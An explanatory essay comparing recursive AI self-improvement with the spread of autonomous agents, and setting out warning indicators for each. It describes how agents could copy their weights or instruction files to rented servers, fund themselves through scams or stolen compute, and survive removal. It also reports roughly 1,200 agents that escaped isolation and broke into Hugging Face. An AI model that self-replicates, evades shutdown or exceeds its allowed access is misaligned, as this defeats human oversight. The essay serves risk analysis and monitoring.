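# Early warning signs: telling fast AI self-improvement from the gradual spread of autonomous agents

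## The two scenarios and why it matters which one is under way

Fast self-improvement and distributed proliferation are two processes through which people could lose control of artificial intelligence. In fast self-improvement, AI systems speed up AI research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion. In distributed proliferation, AI agents multiply across machines, accounts and operators until no single party can oversee or stop them all. The two processes start in different places, and the people who could stop each one are mostly different. Discussions of AI risk often conflate them because both could end with AI systems that no one can correct.

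### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, its weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Both use compute, meaning processing power, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. This matters in both scenarios because a developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies, and an outsider who obtains the weights can run them on a small fraction of the original hardware.

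An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. Ordinary software around the model turns its outputs into actions, such as running code or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. The parts of an agent can therefore be far apart. For example, the weights might be on one company's servers while the loop runs on a rented machine in another country and the instructions and memory are kept in a few text files.

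### Fast self-improvement, step by step

The first step has already happened. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop in July 2025 and reported that the leading companies use AI to speed up their own research, often using new models internally before releasing them to the public.

Next, the research has to yield better models. Some of the gain comes from more chips and some from better software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. As one simple measure of the software gain, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The developer then uses the improved model in the next round of research, where it does a larger share of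 the work than its predecessor did. That share grows until people no longer do any of the necessary work.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first fully automated researchers might need a great deal of computing to match one person, but efficiency gains would reduce the amount needed. With so much extra labour, they guess, the time AI software takes to double in efficiency could fall from about six months to one or two.

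Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then eighteen), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on downwards, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

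For real software, the equivalent measure is how many times capacity doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above one. The research group Epoch estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for new capabilities and for improvements that multiply one another, Eth and Davidson guess that it is between 1 and 4 for AI software generally. Even at 0.7, where progress would slow over time, software capacity would grow about thirtyfold in a little under a year if the first doubling took one month.

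Fully automating research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 as if it did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a narrower term, self-sustaining acceleration, for when AI systems can speed up their own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This is more useful to watch for than self-improvement in general, since almost any technology contributes a little to its own improvement.

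### The doubt about experiments

Testing ideas in AI requires chips. If a million automated researchers share a fixed stock of hardware, most of them may have to wait to use it. We can't rule this out from the historical record, because the software gains that Eth and Davidson rely on came in years when compute was also growing quickly, and the added hardware may have caused some of those gains.

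Eth and Davidson raise the objection themselves and offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the compute. With plentiful labour, a developer could catch bugs before a run starts and stop the run as soon as the result is clear. Research could also move towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and better tools around a model. Training time is a separate constraint, since each new generation can take months, but a developer could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten runs.

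They also concede that each new scale of computing gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries to make, and that a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scale. Considering all this, they lower their estimate from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2, so the loop could fall on either side of the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is above one if labour can readily replace compute and below one if the scarcer of the two limits progress. They estimated it from how the firms' mix of staff and compute shifted as wages changed relative to the price of renting chips.

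Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour can replace compute depended on how they modelled research. It was 2.58 when they counted raw research compute, which means that labour can make up for missing chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which means that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. In the second case, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

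Twenty-seven yearly observations of four firms are weak evidence, and the pessimistic result depends on the least reliable of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments, which is central to the second model, never changed.

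The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could limit progress, but does not model this. Cunningham and colleagues add other possible shortages, including high-quality data and human "taste" in choosing what to study. The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, and new evidence may not settle the disagreement because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Anyone watching for fast self-improvement will probably have to do so without an agreed theory of whether it can happen.

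### Three forms of distributed proliferation

To proliferate, an agent needs somewhere to run, a way to start a copy there, money or stolen resources to keep the copy running, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. The forms of proliferation below differ in what the agent copies and whether anyone gave permission.

In the oldest version of the idea, the agent copies its own weights. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) describes an agent that opens an account with a cloud provider, pays for a virtual machine, installs its weights there and repeats the process. If a graphics chip costs one dollar an hour and the agent can reliably earn more than that, each copy can pay for the next, and the number of copies grows roughly exponentially. Segerie expects growth to plateau at some point but doubts that anyone could then remove the agents,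 because the weights would be on file-sharing networks, copies could lie dormant on private computers, and one surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread. If the model is closed, the agent must first get a very large file past the developer's security. Open releases worry Segerie so much because they remove this obstacle.

An agent can also spread without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 essay about OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, points out that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte. The agent copies its instructions and memory to a new server, installs the free framework and sends its requests to a model hosted by a company. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it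 uses her cloud account to set up a server and start the duplicate. The duplicate becomes a problem when nobody supervises it, or when it turns to scams to pay its bills.

An agent that depends on a hosted model is vulnerable because the provider can refuse service. But the agent can change providers, and could move to an open model once open models are good enough at long tasks. Its text files are easy to alter, and over time the versions that spread best would outnumber the others. According to the essay, the harm would probably be comparable to that of computer viruses, and a catastrophe is unlikely. The essay also predicts that agents of this kind will arrive before agents that steal their own weights, because spreading this way takes much less skill.

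Agents can also proliferate with everyone's permission. A company deploys some, its suppliers and customers deploy others, and the agents begin to interact. Reid and colleagues sort such arrangements by how much governance the agents share. One organisation's controls can cover the whole system if it governs every agent, but not if several organisations share a platform under agreed rules. In open environments, long-running agents work across public infrastructure with no central authority, and their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

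A comment under Segerie's post describes a commercial path to the same outcome. A firm sells AI services at a profit, rents more cloud computing, lets its agent take over renting servers and starting copies, and lets the agent learn from the results. The firm can still shut down faulty copies, so nothing escapes at any stage. The commenter found this more alarming in one respect, because there is no clear point at which to stop. Oversight lapses gradually, possibly without anyone breaking a rule.

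### The dispute over compute for self-spreading agents

Segerie's post drew a sceptical reply that still shapes the debate. The sceptic argued that agents operating illegally would spend their time fighting off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with far fewer chips. If they became rich enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive the police. The sceptic worried more about the millions of models that companies deploy on purpose, some of them to do AI research. The sceptic also thought that tests of self-replication began as a convenient measure of dangerous ability, and that people later mistook them for forecasts.

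Others in the discussion answered that agents good at hacking could steal compute, and might end up with more of it than companies that obey the law. The agents could also steal the companies' advances instead of doing the research themselves. Defenders of the worry noted that suppliers around the world sold and rented out chips with few identity checks, and that an agent could hire people or set up front companies to get them. One participant considered a model with ten terabytes of weights, split across 20 rented machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, and estimated that ordinary data-centre connections would probably be barely enough to carry the traffic. The chips would run at perhaps a fifth to a quarter of capacity.

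The sceptic conceded that the crimes might be hard to stop, but thought that payments for compute would be easier to block and that a larger operation would be easier to find. Another objection was economic: if legitimate firms run the same kinds of agents, competition will push the price of AI services down towards the cost of computing, leaving no profit for a rogue agent that depends on it. This objection does not apply to an agent that steals its compute.

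The two sides were largely answering different questions. The sceptics have a strong case that rogue agents could not keep up with a leading developer, because keeping up takes large-scale experiments and training runs. Their case is much weaker against the claim that a population of rogue agents could survive, since that takes only inference. Neither side had measurements, and much depends on how hard people would try to remove the agents. One participant put the chance of a very cautious response by humanity at around 60 per cent.

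### Why the response depends on the scenario

Fast self-improvement would take place, at least at first, in the research groups of a few companies and the large data centres they use. Outsiders can identify these places, so a government, or a company's own board, could act there. Eth and Davidson want companies to measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. They also suggest a speed limit, for instance five times the recent pace, which a company would promise not to exceed without tighter security and outside approval. Rules that depend on hardware, such as safety tests for any model above a set amount of training compute, would work poorly because capability would rise while the amount of hardware stayed the same. There might also be little time to act, since they think dramatically better systems could follow full automation within months.

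Removing a dispersed population of agents requires many organisations to act. Even for agents made of text files, the response proposed in *Personality self-replicators* depends on hosting firms, model providers and payment services, and no single authority commands all of them. The essay cites the malicious program Emotet as a precedent. In 2021, police from eight countries jointly seized its servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Speed matters here too, because a small population is much easier to remove than a large and varied one. Where the agents are authorised, most will be doing useful work, so removal is the wrong aim. Reid and colleagues instead propose shared rules and common infrastructure, including standards for identifying agents.

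Mistaking one scenario for the other would lead to a response that doesn't work. Halting training at the leading developers would leave the copies that have already spread still running, while a sweep of cloud accounts would not affect a research programme that runs entirely on a company's own machines.

The two processes can also reinforce each other. Faster research produces better models, and agents built on those models are better at earning money and avoiding removal. Model weights might also escape from a developer in the middle of rapid self-improvement, and Eth and Davidson want security that could withstand an AI system's attempt to copy itself out. Agents at large would, in turn, make it harder to slow AI development. One commenter on Segerie's post feared that if companies paused, rogue agents might overtake them. The sceptic replied that a world able to pause AI development could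 also throttle the agents. That seems right for agents that call a hosted model, but much less certain for copies of open weights on private machines.

### Where things stand in late 2026

As of October 2026, nobody has shown either process to be fully under way. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appeared to be strengthening. In August, Reid and colleagues reported that agents were beginning to interact across organisations, some of them with unknown counterparties on the open internet. This falls far short of a population of agents that its operators, hosts and model providers could not shut down even by acting together, and no public evidence establishes that such a population exists.

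The precursors of both scenarios can be measured. For fast self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. For proliferation, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench already tests an agent's ability to obtain resources separately from its ability to copy weights. The research figures are harder to get because outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release, which CSET describes as patchy.

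## Choosing signs that separate the scenarios

A sign is worth watching only if it is more likely under one scenario than another. Much of what people cite as evidence about AI fails this test. Sales, user numbers and benchmark records would all rise if AI research were speeding itself up, but also if companies were simply selling a useful product.

### Diagnostic value

Intelligence analysts often face several explanations that fit the same reports. Richards Heuer (1999) gave them a procedure for choosing between these explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in the chapter of that name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. First, analysts with different perspectives list all the hypotheses they can think of. People are poor at this, and they can't pick the right hypothesis if it isn't on the list. Next, the analysts list the evidence and draw a matrix, with the hypotheses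 across the top and the evidence down the side. They judge how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them has no diagnostic value, even if it looks striking. Heuer's example is a fever, which helps a doctor see that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is.

Heuer designed the procedure to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Dhami (2019) tested it on fifty intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it does so. That result doesn't undermine the idea of diagnostic value, which follows from probability theory and doesn't depend on the procedure.

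Let A and B be two possibilities and E a sign. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if B is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then:

odds of A against B after seeing E = odds of A against B before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks A is a quarter as likely as B, so the odds are 1 to 4, and then sees a sign that is six times as probable under A as under B. The odds become 6 to 4. If A and B are the only possibilities, the probability of A has risen from 20 to 60 per cent. If the sign had been equally probable under both, a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 4.

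Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defined an indicator as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing being watched for were happening. This definition covers the bottom half of the ratio, which is how often the sign appears when that thing isn't happening. The top half, how often the sign appears when it is happening, matters most when a sign fails to appear. If a sign appears in 40 per cent of the cases where A is true and 2 per cent of the cases where B is true, seeing it multiplies the odds of A by 20. Not seeing it multiplies them by only about 0.6 (60 per cent divided by 98), so its absence is only weak evidence against A.

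### Four possibilities

Observers have to compare four possibilities: neither scenario, fast self-improvement only, distributed proliferation only, and both together. If they ask only which of the two scenarios is happening, they may mistake evidence against one for evidence of the other.

The probabilities mean little unless people agree on how to tell when a scenario is under way. For fast self-improvement, a workable test is whether acceleration has become self-sustaining, as Cunningham and colleagues define it. For distributed proliferation, a workable test is whether the population of agents would survive a joint effort to shut it down.

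"Neither" needs the most thought because it covers very different worlds. In one, companies buy more chips and AI progress stays fast without becoming self-reinforcing. In another, criminals run AI agents on stolen accounts and collect the money. These agents would leave many of the same traces as agents with no owner. A watcher who considers only the first world will underestimate how common such traces are under "neither" and will raise the alarm too easily.

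### A worked example: total AI usage rises sharply

These numbers are invented to show the method. An observer first assigns a probability of 80 per cent to neither scenario, 10 per cent to fast self-improvement only, 7 per cent to distributed proliferation only and 3 per cent to both. Then total AI usage rises sharply.

All four possibilities predict this sharp rise. Businesses adopting AI would cause it even if neither scenario were under way. Fast self-improvement would add the work of automated researchers, and proliferating agents would add their own calls to models. The watcher puts the probability of a sharp rise at 0.90 under "neither" and 0.95 under each of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching probability and rescaling to a total of 100 gives 79.1, 10.4, 7.3 and 3.1 per cent, so the estimates have not changed enough to act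 on.

A narrower sign is that investigators find agents with the same instructions at five unrelated hosting firms and can trace no owner. If the probability of this sign is 0.02 without proliferation and 0.40 with it, seeing it raises the chance that proliferation is under way, alone or alongside fast self-improvement, from 10 to 69 per cent. The case in which neither scenario is under way is still eight times as likely as fast self-improvement alone, since the sign is equally probable in both cases. Someone who compared only two possibilities would miss that the overall chance of fast self-improvement also rises, from 13 to 24 per cent. It rises because the watcher believed at the start that the two scenarios tend to occur together.

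The result depends heavily on the 0.02, the probability of seeing the pattern without proliferation. If criminal gangs often leave the same pattern, so that this probability is 0.20, the chance of proliferation rises only to 18 per cent. Most of the work in choosing a sign is estimating how often ordinary causes would produce it.

Splitting a broad sign into parts can make it useful. Total AI usage doesn't help distinguish the two scenarios, but a developer's usage for its own research is relevant to fast self-improvement, and usage by accounts with no identifiable owner is relevant to proliferation.

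### Signs to watch

The table lists eleven signs. A sign marked "leads" should appear before the scenario is under way, and one marked "lags" appears only afterwards. If both scenarios are under way, a watcher should expect the effects in both columns.

| Sign | If neither | If fast self-improvement | If distributed proliferation | Leads or lags | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skill | Steady gains, mainly in coding | Gains extend to choosing and planning research | No extra effect | Leads | Developers, outside testers |
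| Tests of self-copying skill | Steady gains | Faster gains | High scores before any spread | Leads | Developers, outside testers |
| Research output, such as efficiency gains | Steady pace | Pace keeps rising | No extra effect | Lags | Developers; outsiders roughly |
| Capability trend | Keeps step with compute | Steepens without matching compute | No extra effect | Lags | Developers first, then the public |
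| Internal inference | Grows with the business | Takes a rising share of compute | No extra effect | Leads | Developers |
| Gap between internal and public models | Varies with release plans | Widens | No extra effect | Either | Developers |
| Researchers' work | More supervision of AI | People drop out of the research loop | No extra effect | Lags | Developers; outsiders through hiring |
| Unexplained compute | Errors, fraud, crypto-mining | Rare, unless a developer hides a project | Recurs at many hosts | Leads, if caught early | Cloud hosts |
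| Stolen account use | People collect the proceeds | No extra effect | Proceeds pay for more copies | Leads, if caught early | Hosts, model providers, payment firms |
| Linked traffic at unrelated providers | Mostly known products | No extra effect | Same agents, no owner | Lags | Providers that pool records |
| Incident pattern | Scattered; stops when operators act | Clusters inside developers | Recurs after operators shut agents down | Lags | Victims, operators, incident collectors |

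The rows on AI research draw on more existing work than the rows on proliferation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of the CSET workshop, lists indicators of research automation and marks the ones that seemed most valuable or easiest to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics and describes the limits of each. Most of the predictions about proliferation follow from what an agent needs to spread, and nobody can check them against a known case.

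Few people could observe all the signs in the table. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that much of the data on the onset of an explosion will exist only inside the companies that automate their research. Cloud hosts and payment firms hold most of the records on proliferation. A developer could therefore be well placed to notice an intelligence explosion but see very little evidence of proliferation.

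### Leading and lagging signs

Toner and colleagues count benchmarks as leading indicators because AI systems acquire an ability before companies adopt it. But benchmarks do not reproduce real working conditions. Information about how companies use AI reflects those conditions but tends to arrive later.

Toner and colleagues also arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. AI could fully automate research only after mastering the top of the ladder, so evidence from there may come only shortly before full automation. They also knew of no benchmarks for the two highest rungs. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how long AI systems take to climb each lower rung.

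Whether a sign is leading depends on the event it is meant to predict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the metrics of Chan, Padarath and colleagues as lagging proxies, including test results that Chan and colleagues regard as leading. Test results come before a model is widely used in research but after its developer has trained it. Similarly, a shift of compute towards internal inference comes after particular tasks have been automated, but it could come before a self-sustaining acceleration.

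Early signs usually have weaker likelihood ratios than later ones. High scores on coding tests come early, but they are expected under every possibility in the table. A population of agents that keeps returning after repeated removal would be close to proof of proliferation, but by then it would no longer be easy to remove. Someone choosing signs has to accept some ambiguous ones to get early warning, and use the later ones for confirmation.

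### How signs fail

A sign can fail because ordinary growth can also produce it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. A sudden improvement could come from AI speeding up research, but it could also come from better data, or from larger training runs that bring out the benefits of methods people had already invented. Headcount is also unreliable. A developer might employ fewer researchers because AI does their work, or because it has lost funding. It might also hire more as automation advances, since the tasks AI cannot do become more valuable until it can do them too.

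The party being observed may also be able to influence the sign. Toner and colleagues note that companies release information selectively, sometimes to support a story that attracts investment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that some researchers would play down AI's part in major decisions to protect their reputations. A company that counts its models' attempts to sabotage research will miss the attempts they hide, so a falling count could mean better behaviour or better concealment. In the proliferation scenario, an agent that spreads as text files can change its wording, and investigators who search for one fixed pattern will lose track of it.

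Other signs arrive too late. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation moves quickly, companies could sideline their researchers before hiring and firing patterns change. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if research became fully automated, the returns to research effort stayed at their historical estimates, and no other bottleneck appeared. An annual efficiency figure would provide only one or two readings in that time. The calculation leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, so it is closer to a fast case than to a forecast, but a warning system has to handle fast cases.

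The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how a dramatic event can have a modest likelihood ratio. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to work on cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face. The attack resembles distributed proliferation because a large group of agents crossed from one organisation into another, but poor containment explains it almost as well, since the agents belonged to one company and were working on its evaluations. The attack is better evidence that AI agents can act together outside their permitted scope than that an uncontrolled population of them exists. The evidence of proliferation would have been much stronger if agents had kept running elsewhere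 after OpenAI shut down its own.

### The trouble with red lines

Governments and companies might prefer a fixed limit to a table of probabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and a few other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

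Red lines are hard to specify because, as one forecasting researcher said, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to mark. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody can say exactly when a company has crossed it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it through ordinary progress. Making a line more precise therefore often brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1, which means that crossing it is weaker evidence of which scenario is happening.

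Events since the interviews support this. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. If a regulator had set a red line at AI writing most of a developer's code, Anthropic would have crossed it. Yet in September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues judged that the productivity gains were still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though probably approaching it. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed had predicted that AI developers might pass a near-term threshold and find that it was not a big deal.

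Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance. They also worried about timing, because a threshold set too early could block useful work and one set too late would not help when people needed it. Many of them preferred mandatory reporting, which would let governments follow developments without committing to a threshold in advance.

The study is better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and used an AI model to help classify the answers. The reported figures also differ. According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Bodkin and colleagues, reading one of the study's charts, counted 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The argument about specification does not depend on these counts.

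Red lines for proliferation have the same problem. A 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, would forbid any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A user who tells her agent to duplicate itself has given approval, so the copy doesn't cross the red line, even if she later forgets about it and it keeps running on its own. A firm that lets its agents rent servers and start copies has also approved the copying.

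Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This avoids deciding how much automation is too much, and it tests something close to the harm, the loss of human understanding. It would do less to separate the four possibilities, since staff can lose track of AI-written code even when progress is ordinary.

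### When experts read the same evidence in opposite ways

People with different starting beliefs who update by Bayes' rule will move closer together if they agree on how probable each sign is under each possibility. Experts at the CSET workshop often disagreed about these probabilities. Toner and colleagues found that both those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could explain away unfavourable evidence.

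In one of their examples, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To people who expected slow progress, this suggested that the models lacked general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer, and predict rapid improvement once someone fixed it. When AI took over a growing share of research tasks, people who expected fast progress thought each newly automated task would speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expected slow progress could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly would only mean that researchers reached the tasks AI could not do sooner.

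These readings rest on different models of research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20 per cent at their old pace, research would go at most five times as fast. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding-pie model, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. In their explosion model, faster research soon removes each bottleneck. Under all three models, AI will write more code and run more experiments, at least for a time, so figures on those activities cannot show which model is right.

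Observers can still look for signs that would differ between the models. One is how the pace of progress changes as AI does a larger share of the research. If that share rose from 80 to 95 per cent while efficiency kept improving at the same rate, Amdahl's law would explain this more easily than the explosion model would. Toner and colleagues suggest also watching whether researchers keep finding that further progress requires new tasks that are hard to automate. If they do, people are likely to remain involved in the research.

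Neither sign will persuade someone who can always say that the next bottleneck is about to be overcome, or about to appear. It would help if both camps wrote down their probabilities, with dates, before the figures arrived. They might still disagree afterwards, but it would be harder for either to claim it had expected the result all along.

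## Measuring whether AI research is speeding up

People who ask whether AI is speeding up AI research may mean any of three quantities. Work share is the proportion of research tasks that AI does. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. Pace is how fast the resulting models improve.

A rise in one measure need not bring a rise in the others. A developer can hand most of its coding to AI and gain little if its engineers spend most of their time checking the code. Its researchers can produce twice as many ideas without its models improving any faster if it has too few chips to test the extra ideas. Only a faster pace of model improvement is evidence that the self-improvement loop is working, and even that may have another cause, most obviously more chips.

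### Fourteen things a developer could record

The metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cover all three quantities and how well people oversee the research. Chan and colleagues group the metrics by how a company would collect them.

| Source | What the developer records | What it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for behaviour the developer did not intend; the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed performance | Possible work share, pace, oversight |
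| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and speed-up; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Uplift, work share, oversight |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Work share, oversight |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of compute between activities; compute as a share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval | Work share, oversight |

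Only the compute-efficiency metric tracks pace directly. Chan and colleagues want the metrics read together, since each can be misleading alone. For instance, they would worry if AI took a larger part in major decisions while defects in AI-made work were rising. They also want companies to compare safety teams with capabilities teams, because AI might speed up one kind of research more than the other.

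Comparing teams would be unusually informative. If AI working alone beat people working with AI, the people would be adding nothing on those tasks. But a company would have to recruit skilled participants, and the result would depend on how skilled they were. Headcount and spending figures are much easier to collect, since personnel and finance departments already keep them. For the more sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals.

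### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the AI-written share of the company's code at over 80 per cent. This figure counts lines merged to production that a tracking system can attribute to the company's Claude models. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed either, so 80 per cent probably underestimates AI's share. The figure measures only lines of code, though, and much of research is deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

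In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by Epoch. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

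Anthropic drew the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and says it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was grading work that Claude had done. This doesn't necessarily make the figure wrong, but a change in the grader between February and August could shift it even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of tasks and by re-rating February's records with August's grader.

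Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent measures how much of its research and development Claude leads. It would be the same whether the tasks Claude led took a tenth of the time they used to or just as long. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

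OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. That interpretation is safer because a day of agent time counts the same whether it is spent on a good idea or a bad one.

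OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. At both companies, AI had taken over much of the execution, but people still chose the direction.

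### Asking the staff

Uplift is harder to measure than work share because it requires a comparison with what researchers would have produced without AI. The simplest method is to ask researchers for an estimate. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

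There is good reason to discount such answers. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers. They thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Their inexperience with the tools explains part of the gap, and the models have improved greatly since, so the trial is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers in 2026. It is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

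A smaller Anthropic survey had worse problems. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, relying mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

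Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but thought such conversations could push people towards reassuring replies. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

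METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use. It also objected to the question, because research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. METR suggested that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

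### What eight times as much code implies

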